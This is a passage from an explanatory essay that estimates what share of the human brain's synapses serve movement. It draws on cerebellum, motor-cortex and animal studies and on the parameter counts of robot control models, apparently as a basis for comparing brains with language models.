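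It is unclear which of these percentages applies to synapses. If synapses are equally dense throughout the neocortex, the frontal lobe has 41% of them, or about 62 trillion. If every neuron has the same number of inputs, the figure is closer to 51 trillion. The larger number is safer as an upper limit.

Much of the frontal lobe has little direct role in moving the body. If we generously assume that half of it is motor or premotor cortex, those areas would make up about a fifth of the neocortex and have 30 trillion synapses, with 9 trillion in the motor cortex and 21 trillion in the premotor cortex.

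### Basal ganglia, brainstem and spinal cord

There are no separate synapse counts for the basal ganglia or the brainstem, and even neuron counts usually combine them. *All brains are made of this*, which compares 27 species, groups the brainstem, the diencephalon (mainly the thalamus and hypothalamus), and the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) as "rest of brain".

In humans, the group's 0.69 billion neurons would have about 5 trillion synapses if they averaged 7,000 each, as neurons in the neocortex do. The average may be different outside the neocortex, but even if it were twice as high, the group would have about 10 trillion synapses, roughly the lower estimate for the cerebellum. Some of these synapses also serve purposes other than movement, since the thalamus passes sensory signals to the neocortex and the hypothalamus controls hunger and body temperature.

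The spinal cord contains the neurons that drive most of the body's muscles, but it lies outside the brain. None of these totals include it, so its synapses don't need to be subtracted from a brain count.

### Vision, hearing and touch

The senses occupy much more of the neocortex than movement does. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* divides the parts of the human neocortex that contain maps into 117 regions, which together cover 47% of the neocortex's surface. In these maps, neighbouring points on the cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field or on the skin, or to similar pitches of sound. Of these regions, 57 are visual, 34 auditory, 20 somatosensory (concerned with touch and the position of the body) and 6 motor.

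The number of regions does not give each sense's share of the surface, because regions differ in size and the atlas splits some large areas into several. If the motor regions cover about 6% of the surface, matching the motor cortex's share of neurons, the sensory regions cover about 41%. If synapses are evenly spread, the sensory regions would hold roughly 60 trillion of them.

Comparisons between brains and AI models often say that vision takes up 27 to 30% of the human cortex and hearing 7 or 8%, without citing a measurement. As a rough check, subtracting both figures from the 47% in the map data leaves 9 to 13% for touch and movement together, which is compatible with 6% for movement. This makes the popular figures plausible but does not confirm them, because a larger share for vision and a smaller one for hearing would fit equally well.

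They also depend on a broad definition of visual cortex. Primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, takes up only about 2 to 4% of the cortex. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* measured the part that represents the centre of the visual field in 29 people. This part covered between 832 and 1,776 square millimetres in each hemisphere. It is almost half of primary visual cortex, so the whole area covers about 1,700 to 3,600 of the 80,000 to 120,000 square millimetres of cortex in one hemisphere.

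The occipital lobe, at the back of the head, makes up about 12% of the neocortex's volume and has 18% of the neurons in Walløe and colleagues' figures. Visual cortex reaches 27 to 30% only if it includes large areas of the parietal and temporal lobes that help to recognise objects, follow motion and guide the hands. Some of these areas could reasonably count as serving movement or thought instead.

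The same problem affects touch. Moving a hand accurately requires knowing where it is, so part of the somatosensory cortex also helps control movement. Counting this cortex only with the senses avoids counting it twice, but makes the motor share slightly smaller than it would be under a broader definition.

### A low and a high motor share

In the regional figures below, the motor, premotor and sensory areas are parts of the neocortex, so the neocortex total already includes their synapses.

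| Region | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, whole | 16 to 23 billion (measured, depending on method) | 150 trillion (measured from samples) |
| Motor cortex | 1.3 billion (measured) | 9 trillion (estimate) |
| Premotor cortex | no separate count | up to 21 trillion (assumption) |
| Visual, auditory and somatosensory cortex | 7 to 9 billion (estimate) | 60 trillion (estimate) |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion (measured) | 10 to 21 trillion (estimate) |
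| Basal ganglia, brainstem and diencephalon | 0.69 billion (measured) | 5 trillion (estimate) |
| Spinal cord | outside the brain | outside the brain |

A low estimate of the motor share includes only the motor cortex and the cerebellum, with 360,000 inputs per Purkinje cell. A high estimate adds the premotor cortex and all the deep structures, with 750,000 inputs per Purkinje cell.

| Synapses, in trillions | Low | High |
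|---|---|---|
| Motor and premotor cortex | 9 | 30 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 21 |
| Basal ganglia, brainstem and diencephalon | 0 | 5 |
| Total for movement | 19 | 56 |
| Total for the brain | 165 | 176 |
| Motor share | 12% | 32% |

Both shares would be larger if the neocortex had fewer synapses, because the estimate for the cerebellum would stay the same. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' cubic millimetre of cortex suggests it has about 80 trillion, which would raise the low share to 16% and the high share to 40%.

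The low estimate could also fall, since it counts the whole cerebellum as motor. The motor cortex alone has about 5% of the brain's synapses. Classifying the entire frontal lobe as motor would raise the high estimate to 88 of 176 trillion synapses, or half, but that would mean counting areas people use for planning and judgement as motor areas.

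## Can movement be separated from thinking?

Subtracting the motor share from the brain's synapse count makes sense only if the subtracted synapses are used only for movement. Some brain tissue nearly meets this condition. But about half of the cerebellum seems to serve language, memory and attention rather than movement, and in mice the same neurons often carry information about both what the animal sees and how it is moving.

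Most of the evidence comes from recordings and brain scans, which can show that a signal is present in a region but not that a task depends on that region. If part of the cerebellum becomes active when someone reads, reading may depend on that part, or the part may only receive a copy of signals that other regions use for reading. To find out which, researchers have to study people or animals in whom the region is damaged, missing or temporarily disabled.

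### Language and memory in the cerebellum

The estimates of the motor share given so far, 12% and 32% of the brain's synapses, count the whole cerebellum as motor. Buckner, Krienen and colleagues (2011), in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, tested how much of it is linked to the motor areas of the neocortex. They used functional MRI, which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, in 1,000 people who were resting in the scanner. Regions whose activity rises and falls together are probably connected, even if only through other regions. The mapping had three steps:

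1. The researchers grouped areas of the neocortex into networks with similar patterns of activity, using one version with 7 networks and another with 17.
2. For each point in the cerebellum, they found the network whose activity matched that point most closely.
3. They assigned the point to that network alone.

Most of the cerebellum matched association areas, the parts of the neocortex that combine information rather than handle a single sense or send commands to muscles. FreeSurfer's download page for the map, *Cerebellar Parcellation Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, describes this as "the majority" of the cerebellum. *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression* cites the same study as evidence that about half of the cerebellar cortex serves higher cognition and emotion. Half is the safer figure, since the descriptions probably differ because some association networks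 deal with attention and guiding action, which not everyone would call higher cognition.

*Resting state cortico-cerebellar functional connectivity networks* points out that assigning each point to a single network hides any overlap. A point that matched a memory network slightly better than a motor network would count entirely as memory. The map also relies on activity at rest, so it shows what each part of the cerebellum is linked to but not what it does.

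King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, scanned 24 volunteers during 26 tasks, with 47 conditions in total, that covered movement, cognition and emotion. The volunteers had about ten hours of practice first, so that they would not still be learning the tasks in the scanner. From the activity, the researchers divided the cerebellum into ten regions and named each after the conditions that best described it. *Population-wide cerebellar growth models of children and adolescents* lists the names. Two regions are named after pressing buttons with the left or right hand, one after rapid eye movements, and one after watching other people's actions. The other six are named after divided attention (two regions), following a story, understanding words, producing words, and recalling one's own past. The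 boundaries also predicted where activity would change in a new set of tasks better than maps based on anatomy or on scans at rest.

The cerebellum's motor areas are fairly compact. Anatomists divide the cerebellum into ten lobules, and *Update cerebellum and cognition* places the motor areas in the first five, with extensions into the sixth and eighth. In *Language and the Cerebellum*, Jobson, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) found that movement, working memory and language comprehension activated mostly separate parts of the cerebellum. This helps the case for subtraction because the motor tissue can be subtracted without the rest, although the amount to subtract falls by about half.

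Language provides the most detailed recent evidence. In *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, Casto, Poliak and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the cerebellum that respond to both written and spoken language. The paper's abstract reports four such regions in scans of 754 people. In further experiments with 732 people, three of the regions had mixed responses, while one responded to language but not to a range of other tasks. Casto says in MIT News' *Satellite language network in the brain* that this region's contribution to language "seems pretty similar" to that of the language areas in the neocortex.

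Similar activity in the cerebellum and the cortical language areas doesn't show that they contribute to language in similar ways. Scans of the cerebellum may largely reflect the signals it receives, so a region there could look like a language area only because language areas send signals to it. Casto told The Transmitter, in *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas*, that the region's function is still unknown.

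One unusual case counts against the idea that the cerebellum's response to language simply echoes activity in the neocortex. Each side of the cerebellum normally communicates with the opposite side of the neocortex. Most people process language mainly in the left neocortex, so the right cerebellum usually processes more language than the left. *The cerebellum specializes for language* describes a person called EG, whose right cerebellum lacks its normal input from the left neocortex. EG's right cerebellum still responds to language, and one region of it responds more strongly to language than to other tasks. However, language signals might reach it by another route, and EG is only one person.

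### Thinking after damage to the cerebellum

In 1998, Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients whose disease affected only the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, working memory and finding words. Some had difficulty with spatial tasks, and some became emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately. Neurologists now call this pattern the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome, or Schmahmann's syndrome. The syndrome followed damage to the posterior lobe, where the scans show most of the language and memory regions. Damage to the anterior lobe, which contains most of the motor areas, caused only minor changes in thinking.

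This is much better evidence than a scan that thinking needs the cerebellum, because patients had deficits when the tissue stopped working normally. It also links thought to the same half of the cerebellum as the scans do. But the study had only 20 patients, and not every later study has found such broad deficits. According to *The cerebellum and cognitive neural networks*, severe language loss is less common after cerebellar damage in adults, while subtle problems are frequent. A stroke in the neocortex's language areas can leave a person almost unable to speak or understand, so the cerebellum's role in language seems to be smaller, or easier for other regions to take over.

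*Language Processing in Posterior Fossa Tumour Patients* cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the posterior cerebellum helped healthy volunteers retrieve words with related meanings. Because stimulation changed their performance, this region must contribute something to the task, but the experiment doesn't show that people need it to find words.

### People born without a cerebellum

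If thinking depends heavily on the cerebellum, people born without one should be unable to think normally. In every well-studied case, such people had problems with both movement and thinking. They walked late and had slurred speech, and the reports also describe delayed language, low intelligence and poor results at school. *Small but Mighty*, a review of ten myths about the cerebellum, includes the claim, common in popular accounts, that these people are almost unaffected.

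When Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old Chinese woman without a cerebellum in 2015, news reports counted only nine people known to have lived without one. She had started speaking intelligibly at about age six and walking unaided at seven. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that the condition often causes early death, that data on living patients are scarce and inconsistent, and that most patients have small remnants of cerebellar tissue. The patients who survive long enough to be studied may therefore be the least severely affected.

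The cognitive problems may not all come from the missing cerebellum. Agenesis, the failure of an organ to develop, can result from a genetic mutation, premature birth or bleeding around the time of birth, and each of these can also harm other parts of the brain. The patient in that case study also had polymicrogyria, a malformation in which the neocortex has too many small folds. But a brain that develops without a cerebellum has years to adapt, so these cases may understate what the cerebellum normally does.

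People without a cerebellum can still learn to talk and understand others, even though it normally holds four fifths of the brain's neurons. This is less surprising if capacity is measured in synapses rather than neurons, since the cerebellum has only 6 to 12% of the brain's synapses. These cases suggest that the cerebellum improves thinking but is not essential to it, so losing it would impair more than movement.

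### Movement signals across the mouse brain

The cerebellum's motor and cognitive regions are mostly in different places, but recordings from mice suggest that movement and other functions can share cells elsewhere in the brain.

In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of six mice while a camera filmed each mouse's face. Most of the recordings took place in darkness. Sniffing, whisking and other facial movements predicted 21% of the variation in the activity of these visual neurons. In three other mice, the researchers recorded from eight parts of the brain at once. Facial movements predicted an average of 21.9% of the variation there, and 35.7% in the thalamus.

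When the mice saw pictures, the same population of neurons carried both the visual information and the information about movement. A simplified example with two neurons shows how this can work. Let s be the strength of a visual signal and m the strength of a movement signal:

activity of neuron A = s + m

activity of neuron B = s − m

Adding the two activities gives 2s, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2m. Other neurons can therefore recover either signal without interference from the other, but neither A nor B is a "movement neuron" that a count could leave out. In the real recordings, however, the visual and movement signals overlapped along one dimension, in which the whole population's activity rose or fell together.

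In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) studied decision-making in eleven mice trained to lick a spout for water on the side where they saw lights or heard clicks. Over 22 sessions, the researchers imaged the upper surface of the neocortex and built a model that predicted its activity from three groups of variables: features of the task, such as the stimulus and the mouse's choice; movements the task required, such as licking; and everything else the mouse did, including fidgeting and whisking.

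Musall and colleagues measured each group in two ways. They first asked how much of the variation in activity the group could predict by itself. They then scrambled the group's timing in the full model and measured how much predictive power was lost:

unique contribution = variation predicted by the full model − variation predicted after scrambling the group

| Variables | Predicted alone | Unique contribution |
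|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Required movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The task variables predicted 17.6% by themselves, but only 2.9 percentage points of that were unique to them. The model could also predict the other 14.7 points from movements, because mice tend to move at predictable moments in a task, such as when a light appears or a reward is due. Activity that seems to represent a decision might therefore reflect a movement, and the reverse is also possible.

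The word "dominated" in the paper's title could mislead, because the full model predicted only 41.2% of the variation. The rest was not predictable from any of the variables, at least in the way this model combined them. Cognitive signals also remain after researchers account for movement. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* found that neurons in a frontal area carried information about previous trials that posture and movement could not fully explain.

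The largest survey is the International Brain Laboratory's *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), which combined recordings from 699 probe insertions in 139 mice across 12 laboratories. Each mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. The researchers then tried to estimate the wheel's speed from the activity in each brain area. To avoid counting coincidences, they checked whether the same activity could "predict" wheel movements from unrelated sessions equally well. They could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of 201 areas (81%).

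An area can carry a movement signal without controlling movement, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that 81% of the mouse brain controls its paws. Meshulam and colleagues list several other reasons why an area might carry such a signal. Motor areas send copies of their commands elsewhere, which helps the senses discount changes that the animal causes itself. The moving body also sends sensations back to the brain, and general alertness tends to rise with movement. In earlier experiments, silencing an area that showed task-related activity sometimes had little effect on behaviour. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* notes a similar pattern in fruit flies, where brain activity during walking is much more widespread than walking requires.

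The survey also found decision signals in regions usually considered motor. In the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, the activity of about 4% of neurons across the brain differed depending on whether the coming turn was left or right. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum. But in this task, choosing means preparing to turn the wheel in one direction, so the experiment cannot separate deciding from preparing to move.

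Mouse results may also not apply fully to people. In 2023, Bharath Talluri, Hendrikje Nienborg and colleagues reported that spontaneous movements explained very little of the activity in the visual cortex of macaques once the researchers accounted for changes in what the animals saw. Macaques are much more closely related to humans than mice are, so single neurons in human visual cortex could mix vision and movement less than they do in mice. The mouse recordings should therefore not be used to estimate how much of the human brain is shared.

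### Planning regions in human motor cortex

The primary motor cortex seems the safest part of the neocortex to subtract. In the textbook picture, it contains a continuous map of the body, with the foot at the top, the hand in the middle and the face at the bottom.

Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found gaps in this map. They scanned seven adults at rest for three to thirty hours each, far longer than usual. In each person, three regions on each side of the brain lay between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. These regions were strongly linked to each other and to the cingulo-opercular network, which helps people start actions and keep to a goal. The foot, hand and mouth areas had weaker links to that network. The same pattern appeared in averaged scans from several large studies, including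 4,000 people from the UK Biobank.

Two of the adults also did a task that separated planning a hand or foot movement from carrying it out. The regions in the gaps were more active during planning than during the movement, but the hand and foot areas were not. The preprint *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) found that the network responded 3.4 times as strongly to the cue to move as to the movement.

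Gordon and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex contains a system for planning whole-body actions. This is evidence that the motor cortex does more than send commands to muscles, but it is weak evidence that people use it for reasoning or language. Planning to lift a foot is still motor work, so it can reasonably be included when subtracting the control of movement. Links between these regions and a control network also don't show that thinking would suffer without the regions. Gordon and colleagues did scan one person who had lost large parts of the motor cortex to strokes around the time of birth, but this person could still move well, so other tissue must have taken over.

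### Intelligence without movement

People who have hardly ever moved can show whether thinking depends on practice at moving. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease, kills the neurons in the spinal cord and brainstem that drive the muscles but spares most of the brain. Children with severe forms never walk, and some never sit up. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported testing 96 children and adolescents with the disease, along with siblings and healthy children for comparison. The patients' average intelligence was in the normal range.

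The group included children with milder forms, some of whom could walk. At that time, few infants with the most severe form lived to school age, so the study provides little evidence about children who have been almost completely paralysed since birth. Such children are hard to test when they can't speak or point, and a low score may reflect difficulty taking the test rather than lower ability. Cerebral palsy is more common but harder to interpret, because the injury that impairs movement is in the brain and often affects other abilities directly. Adults paralysed by a brainstem stroke can usually still think clearly, but they learned to think while they could move.

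The results for spinal muscular atrophy suggest that normal intelligence does not require much experience of controlling a body. They do not show that the brain's motor tissue is unnecessary for thought, because these children still have a motor cortex and a cerebellum, which may serve functions other than movement. The children also don't seem to be much more intelligent than others, though one might expect them to be if the brain could easily use its spare motor capacity for reasoning.

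### Which tissue is fair to subtract?

The best candidates are the motor cortex and the motor half of the cerebellum. Damage to either mainly affects movement, and the scans link both to the body more than to language or memory. The motor cortex has about 9 trillion synapses by the earlier estimate. The cerebellum's circuit is much the same throughout, so half of its tissue should have about half of its 10 to 21 trillion synapses. This gives

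low: (9 + 5) / 165 ≈ 8%

high: (9 + 10.5) / 176 ≈ 11%

of the brain's synapses.

The cognitive half of the cerebellum should stay in the count. The premotor cortex and the deep structures are harder to classify. The basal ganglia, for example, form circuits with both the motor areas and the frontal areas used for planning. These regions and the cognitive half of the cerebellum account for the remaining 21 percentage points of the high estimate of 32%.

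There is no single figure for the share of the brain's synapses used for movement, because some synapses serve both movement and thought. The share is up to 32% if we count every synapse that may help with movement, and 8 to 11% if we count only those that do little else.

For a comparison with a language model, we only need to know how much of the brain a person would still need to think but not move. That person would have to keep the shared tissue, so the smaller share is the better one to subtract. It could still be somewhat too small, because a brain without a body to control might need less shared tissue. In the example with two neurons, carrying both signals takes two neurons, but carrying the visual signal alone takes only one. How much less tissue the brain would need depends on how much capacity the control of movement takes up.

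## How much capacity does controlling a body need?

People use at least 8% of their synapses for little except movement, but controlling a body might take far fewer. One way to find out how much capacity movement needs is to study animals with heavier or more agile bodies than ours. Another is to study robots, because engineers know exactly how many parameters each controller has.

### The encephalization quotient

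Biologists have long suspected that large bodies take up brain capacity, since elephants have much heavier brains than people without being cleverer. In 1973 Harry Jerison proposed a correction, the encephalization quotient or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, give his formula, with both masses in grams:

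expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^0.667

EQ = actual brain mass / expected brain mass

A 70-kilogram man has an expected brain mass of about 205 grams. The four men in Azevedo and colleagues' study had brains averaging 1,509 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.4. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports an elephant brain of 4,619 grams, which gives an EQ of 1.3.

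The correction assumes, as *Whatever you want* puts it, that "larger brains are required to run larger bodies", and that any remaining capacity is available for intelligence. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the high human EQ is usually taken to mean that a brain that is large for its body uses a smaller proportion of its tissue to run that body, which frees the rest for more demanding work. This is the motor-control objection applied to animals instead of language models.

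Taken literally, the formula implies that a man's body needs 205 grams of his 1,509-gram brain, or 14%. That happens to be close to the low estimate of the human motor share. But 205 grams is the expected mass of the whole brain in a typical mammal of his size, including the parts it uses to see, remember and decide, so it must overstate how much brain the body needs.

EQ also divides brain mass by the mass expected for the animal's body size, whereas the motor-control objection calls for subtracting the expected mass. The man's EQ is 5.6 times the elephant's, but subtraction leaves the man with about 1,300 grams and the elephant with about 1,100.

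### Brain size and test results in primates

If EQ measured spare capacity, animals with a high EQ should do better on tests of intelligence. Robert Deaner and colleagues checked this in 2007, using an earlier ranking of primates by their performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that they compared eight measures of brain size. Overall brain size and neocortex size both predicted the ranking well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not.

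For example, capuchin monkeys have a higher encephalization quotient (EQ) than gorillas, but great apes such as gorillas behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests.

van Schaik and colleagues found the same pattern with a single, more uniform test. Experimenters had shown 421 animals from 41 primate species a reward, hidden it under one of three identical cups, and let the animal choose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains chose correctly more often. The result was weak across all 41 species and lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, but many species were represented by only a few animals. Among the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the link was strong, and doubling brain mass went with about eight percentage points more correct choices. EQ predicted nothing in either sample.

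van Schaik and colleagues also found that larger-brained species did better when there was no delay at all, so the test probably measures attention as well as memory. The study is not a fully independent check on Deaner's, because Carel van Schaik was an author of both.

These results suggest that EQ corrects too much for body size, but they do not show that controlling a body takes no brain capacity. Deaner objected to removing the whole effect of body size, but he thought some correction was probably needed, because men have larger brains than women on average without consistently higher IQs, and because elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

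*A farewell to EQ* tries to estimate how much more brain a larger body needs by comparing males and females of the same primate species, in species where one sex is much larger. The two sexes should be about equally intelligent, so any difference in their brain size should reflect the difference in their bodies. The best estimate of the exponent relating brain size to body mass was about 0.27, compared with 0.667 in Jerison's formula. With an exponent of 0.27, an animal with twice the body mass would need 21% more brain to run its body, rather than the 59% more implied by Jerison's exponent.

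van Schaik and colleagues give a formula for this "somatic" brain, 0.065 × (body mass)^0.27. If the units are the same as Jerison's, it assigns a 70-kilogram man only 1.3 grams, less than a thousandth of his brain. That can't be the amount of tissue people actually use to move, since the motor cortex alone is far heavier. The two formulas disagree about the cost of a human body by a factor of more than 150, and neither was fitted to measurements of motor tissue. The exponent is more useful than the total, because it says how the cost grows with size.

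All these correlations are also hard to interpret because large-brained primates may see better and control their hands better. Brain size would then predict test scores even if much of the extra tissue served the senses and movement. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) reports in its abstract that brain size predicted sensory, motor and cognitive abilities about equally strongly, and that primate cognition "tightly coevolved with sensory and motor functions". Because the three abilities increased together, comparing primates can't show how much of a larger brain each one uses.

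### Neuron number and body mass

Brain mass is an imperfect measure of capacity because neurons differ in size. A milligram of grey matter from the cortex holds about 21,000 neurons in humans and 3,700 in elephants. Counting neurons removes the effect of cell size.

The neurons most directly connected to the body increase slowly with body size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species. Outside the cortex and cerebellum, in the parts from the brainstem to the basal ganglia, the smoky shrew has 6 million neurons and a human has 690 million, 115 times as many. The human body is roughly ten thousand times heavier than the shrew's, which weighs a few grams. The human cortex has 1,633 times as many neurons as the shrew's, and the human cerebellum has 3,285 times as many.

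*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* gives the exponents that relate neuron number to body mass in mammals other than primates. They can be converted into the increase expected for a body a thousand times heavier:

| Part of the brain | Exponent | Increase in neurons for 1,000 times the body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 0.455 | 23 times |
| Cerebellum | 0.561 | 48 times |
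| Rest of the brain | 0.299 | 8 times |

The whale had significantly fewer neurons in the rest of the brain than even this shallow trend predicts. The elephant is an even clearer case, with 0.74 billion neurons in these structures compared with 0.69 billion in humans. Adult male African elephants weigh around five tonnes, so a body some seventy times heavier than a human's apparently needs hardly any more neurons there.

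This is mechanically plausible. A larger leg has bigger muscles but the same joints, and a command to bend the knee contains no more information for a large knee than a small one. Bigger animals also have more skin to cover with sensors, but they can space the sensors further apart.

Herculano-Houzel has argued that neuron numbers are only loosely tied to body mass. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) object in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron numbers "evolve in tandem with body mass" in birds and mammals, so a large extinct animal could have had many neurons without being unusually clever. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how reliable a trend is with how steep it is. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, body mass accounts for 93% of the variation in the brain's neuron count among eight carnivore species and 89% among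 eleven primates, so the trend is reliable. But its steepness differs between the groups, with a doubling of body mass going with 41% more neurons in the carnivores (an exponent of 0.49) and 71% more in the primates (0.78).

Animals of the same body size have very different numbers of neurons in different groups, which suggests that body size doesn't determine the number. Among the carnivores studied, the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex showed no reliable relationship with body mass. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* compared mice with one another and found that heavier mice didn't have more neurons, but this is weak evidence because mice of one species don't differ much in size.

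Large mammals do tend to have more neurons, as the critics say, but the animal data give little reason to think that the extra neurons are there to move a heavier body.

### The elephant's cerebellum

Controlling an agile body may take more neurons than controlling a heavy one. The elephant brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, and 250.7 billion of them are in the cerebellum. The cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, although it weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex. These figures are doubled counts from half the brain of one adult male, so they don't show how much elephants vary.

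Mammals usually have about four cerebellar neurons for every neuron in the cortex, and humans fit this pattern. The elephant has 45. At the usual ratio, its cerebellum would have about 24 billion neurons, which leaves the other 227 billion or so unexplained.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the trunk may explain the elephant's relatively large cerebellum. The trunk has no bones or joints, so it can bend anywhere along its length, and the elephant constantly uses its sensitive tip to explore and handle objects. They call this speculation. They also considered whether the very low sounds elephants use to communicate could be the explanation, since bats and toothed whales also have unusual calls and relatively large cerebella. But the cerebellum of echolocating bats is relatively large only because their cortex is small, which weakened the comparison.

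African elephants have two finger-like tips on their trunks and often pinch objects between them, while Asian elephants have one and tend to wrap the trunk around things. The second finger doesn't appear to need a larger cerebellum. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (Shah, Heise and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cerebellum weighs almost the same in both, 978 grams in African elephants and 977 in Asian ones. It makes up more of the brain's weight in African elephants, 22.3% compared with 19.1%, because Asian elephants have heavier brains, so this difference doesn't seem to support the trunk explanation.

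The trunk is also a sense organ. *Comparative neuronal morphology of the cerebellar cortex* proposes that the elephant's cerebellum may be large because it monitors and adjusts how the animal gathers information through touch and smell. If so, some of the extra neurons are needed for sensing with the trunk, and they would be hard to separate from those needed to move it.

If the trunk does account for all 227 billion extra neurons, and most are granule cells with 100 to 200 output synapses each (the rough figure for humans), they would make 23 to 45 trillion synapses. Nobody has counted these synapses in an elephant, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it suggests that a single very dexterous limb could use as many synapses as the human brain uses for all movement, which is 19 to 56 trillion in estimates that count the whole cerebellum as motor.

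The elephant also weakens the idea that total neuron number measures intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best guide to an animal's cognitive abilities was the combined number of neurons in its cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant would be well ahead of people. The 2014 paper favours the number in the cortex alone. Popular accounts such as *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* go further and leave the cerebellum out altogether, which fits the elephant but is hard to reconcile with the cognitive problems of people whose cerebellum is damaged.

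### The brain and nerve cord of a fly

In mammals, motor tissue is mixed in with other neural tissue. The two are more separate in a fruit fly, which has a brain in its head and a nerve cord in its body, the counterpart of the spinal cord, that contains the circuits driving the legs and wings. Researchers have mapped both the brain and the nerve cord as connectomes, which record every neuron and the synapses between them.

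The FlyWire project's map of an adult female fly brain, published in 2024, contains about 139,000 neurons. Maps of the nerve cord show roughly 15,000 neurons with cell bodies in the cord, or about 23,000 counting fibres that enter from the brain and the sense organs. The smaller number is the right one to add to the brain's total, so the cord has about 10% of the fly's central neurons. Around 1,300 neurons carry signals from the brain down to the cord.

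The cord can control some movement without the brain, since a fly without a head can still stand and groom. But the brain controls when and where the fly walks, and it steers flight, so some of its neurons also control movement. The 10% is therefore a lower limit for control of the body, and it excludes the senses. More than half of the brain's neurons, about 77,000, lie entirely within the optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes. That is about five times as many neurons as the whole cord has for six legs and two wings.

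Flies have small brains for reasons of weight and energy, and their neurons differ from ours. Still, 15,000 neurons are enough to coordinate the walking, grooming and wingbeats of an agile flier, so basic movement can evidently be controlled with few neurons.

### How large are robot control models?

Most recent general-purpose robot controllers are vision-language-action models. They take in camera images, a written instruction such as "fold the shirt" and the robot's current joint positions, and produce the next movements. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then add a part that generates movement and train the combined model on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

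In the models from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, a vision and language network processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the "action expert", takes that network's internal activity as input and starts with a block of random numbers, one for each joint at each of the next 50 moments. It adjusts these numbers in about ten steps until they form a smooth movement. The robot carries out some or all of that movement, and the model then processes new images.

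The figures below are the developers' own, for models they described in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Pretrained vision and language part | Part that produces movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 3.3 billion | 3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| π0.6 | Physical Intelligence | 4.9 billion | 4 billion | 0.86 billion |
| GR00T N1 | Nvidia | 2.2 billion | 1.34 billion | 0.86 billion |
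| GEN-0 | Generalist AI | more than 10 billion in the largest version | not published | not published |
| Gemini Robotics | Google DeepMind | not published | not published | not published |

The part that produces movement has between 9% and 39% of the parameters in the three models for which both numbers are known. But movement also depends on the vision and language network, which locates the shirt and its edges. Training on robot data usually adjusts that network too. The total is therefore the safer figure for seeing and moving together, although the network also stores a great deal that no robot needs for folding clothes.

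Balance and posture need even less capacity. The largest version of Nvidia's SONIC, a 2025 controller that makes a humanoid robot copy recorded human movements, has 42 million parameters. It receives a target movement and the state of the robot's body rather than camera images, so it doesn't have to recognise anything.

These small models can do useful work. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. A version of π0.6 that continued to learn from its own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks it finished per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved its failures. Its tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

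None of these models is as reliable as a person. Nvidia's GR00T N1 completed 77% of its attempts at tasks on a real humanoid robot after training on all the demonstrations for those tasks, and 43% after training on a tenth of them. Google DeepMind reported an average success rate of 79% for Gemini Robotics on long, delicate jobs, such as folding origami and packing a lunch box, after extra training on each. The companies chose and scored the tasks themselves, and the tests differ too much to rank the models.

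### Do larger robot models work better?

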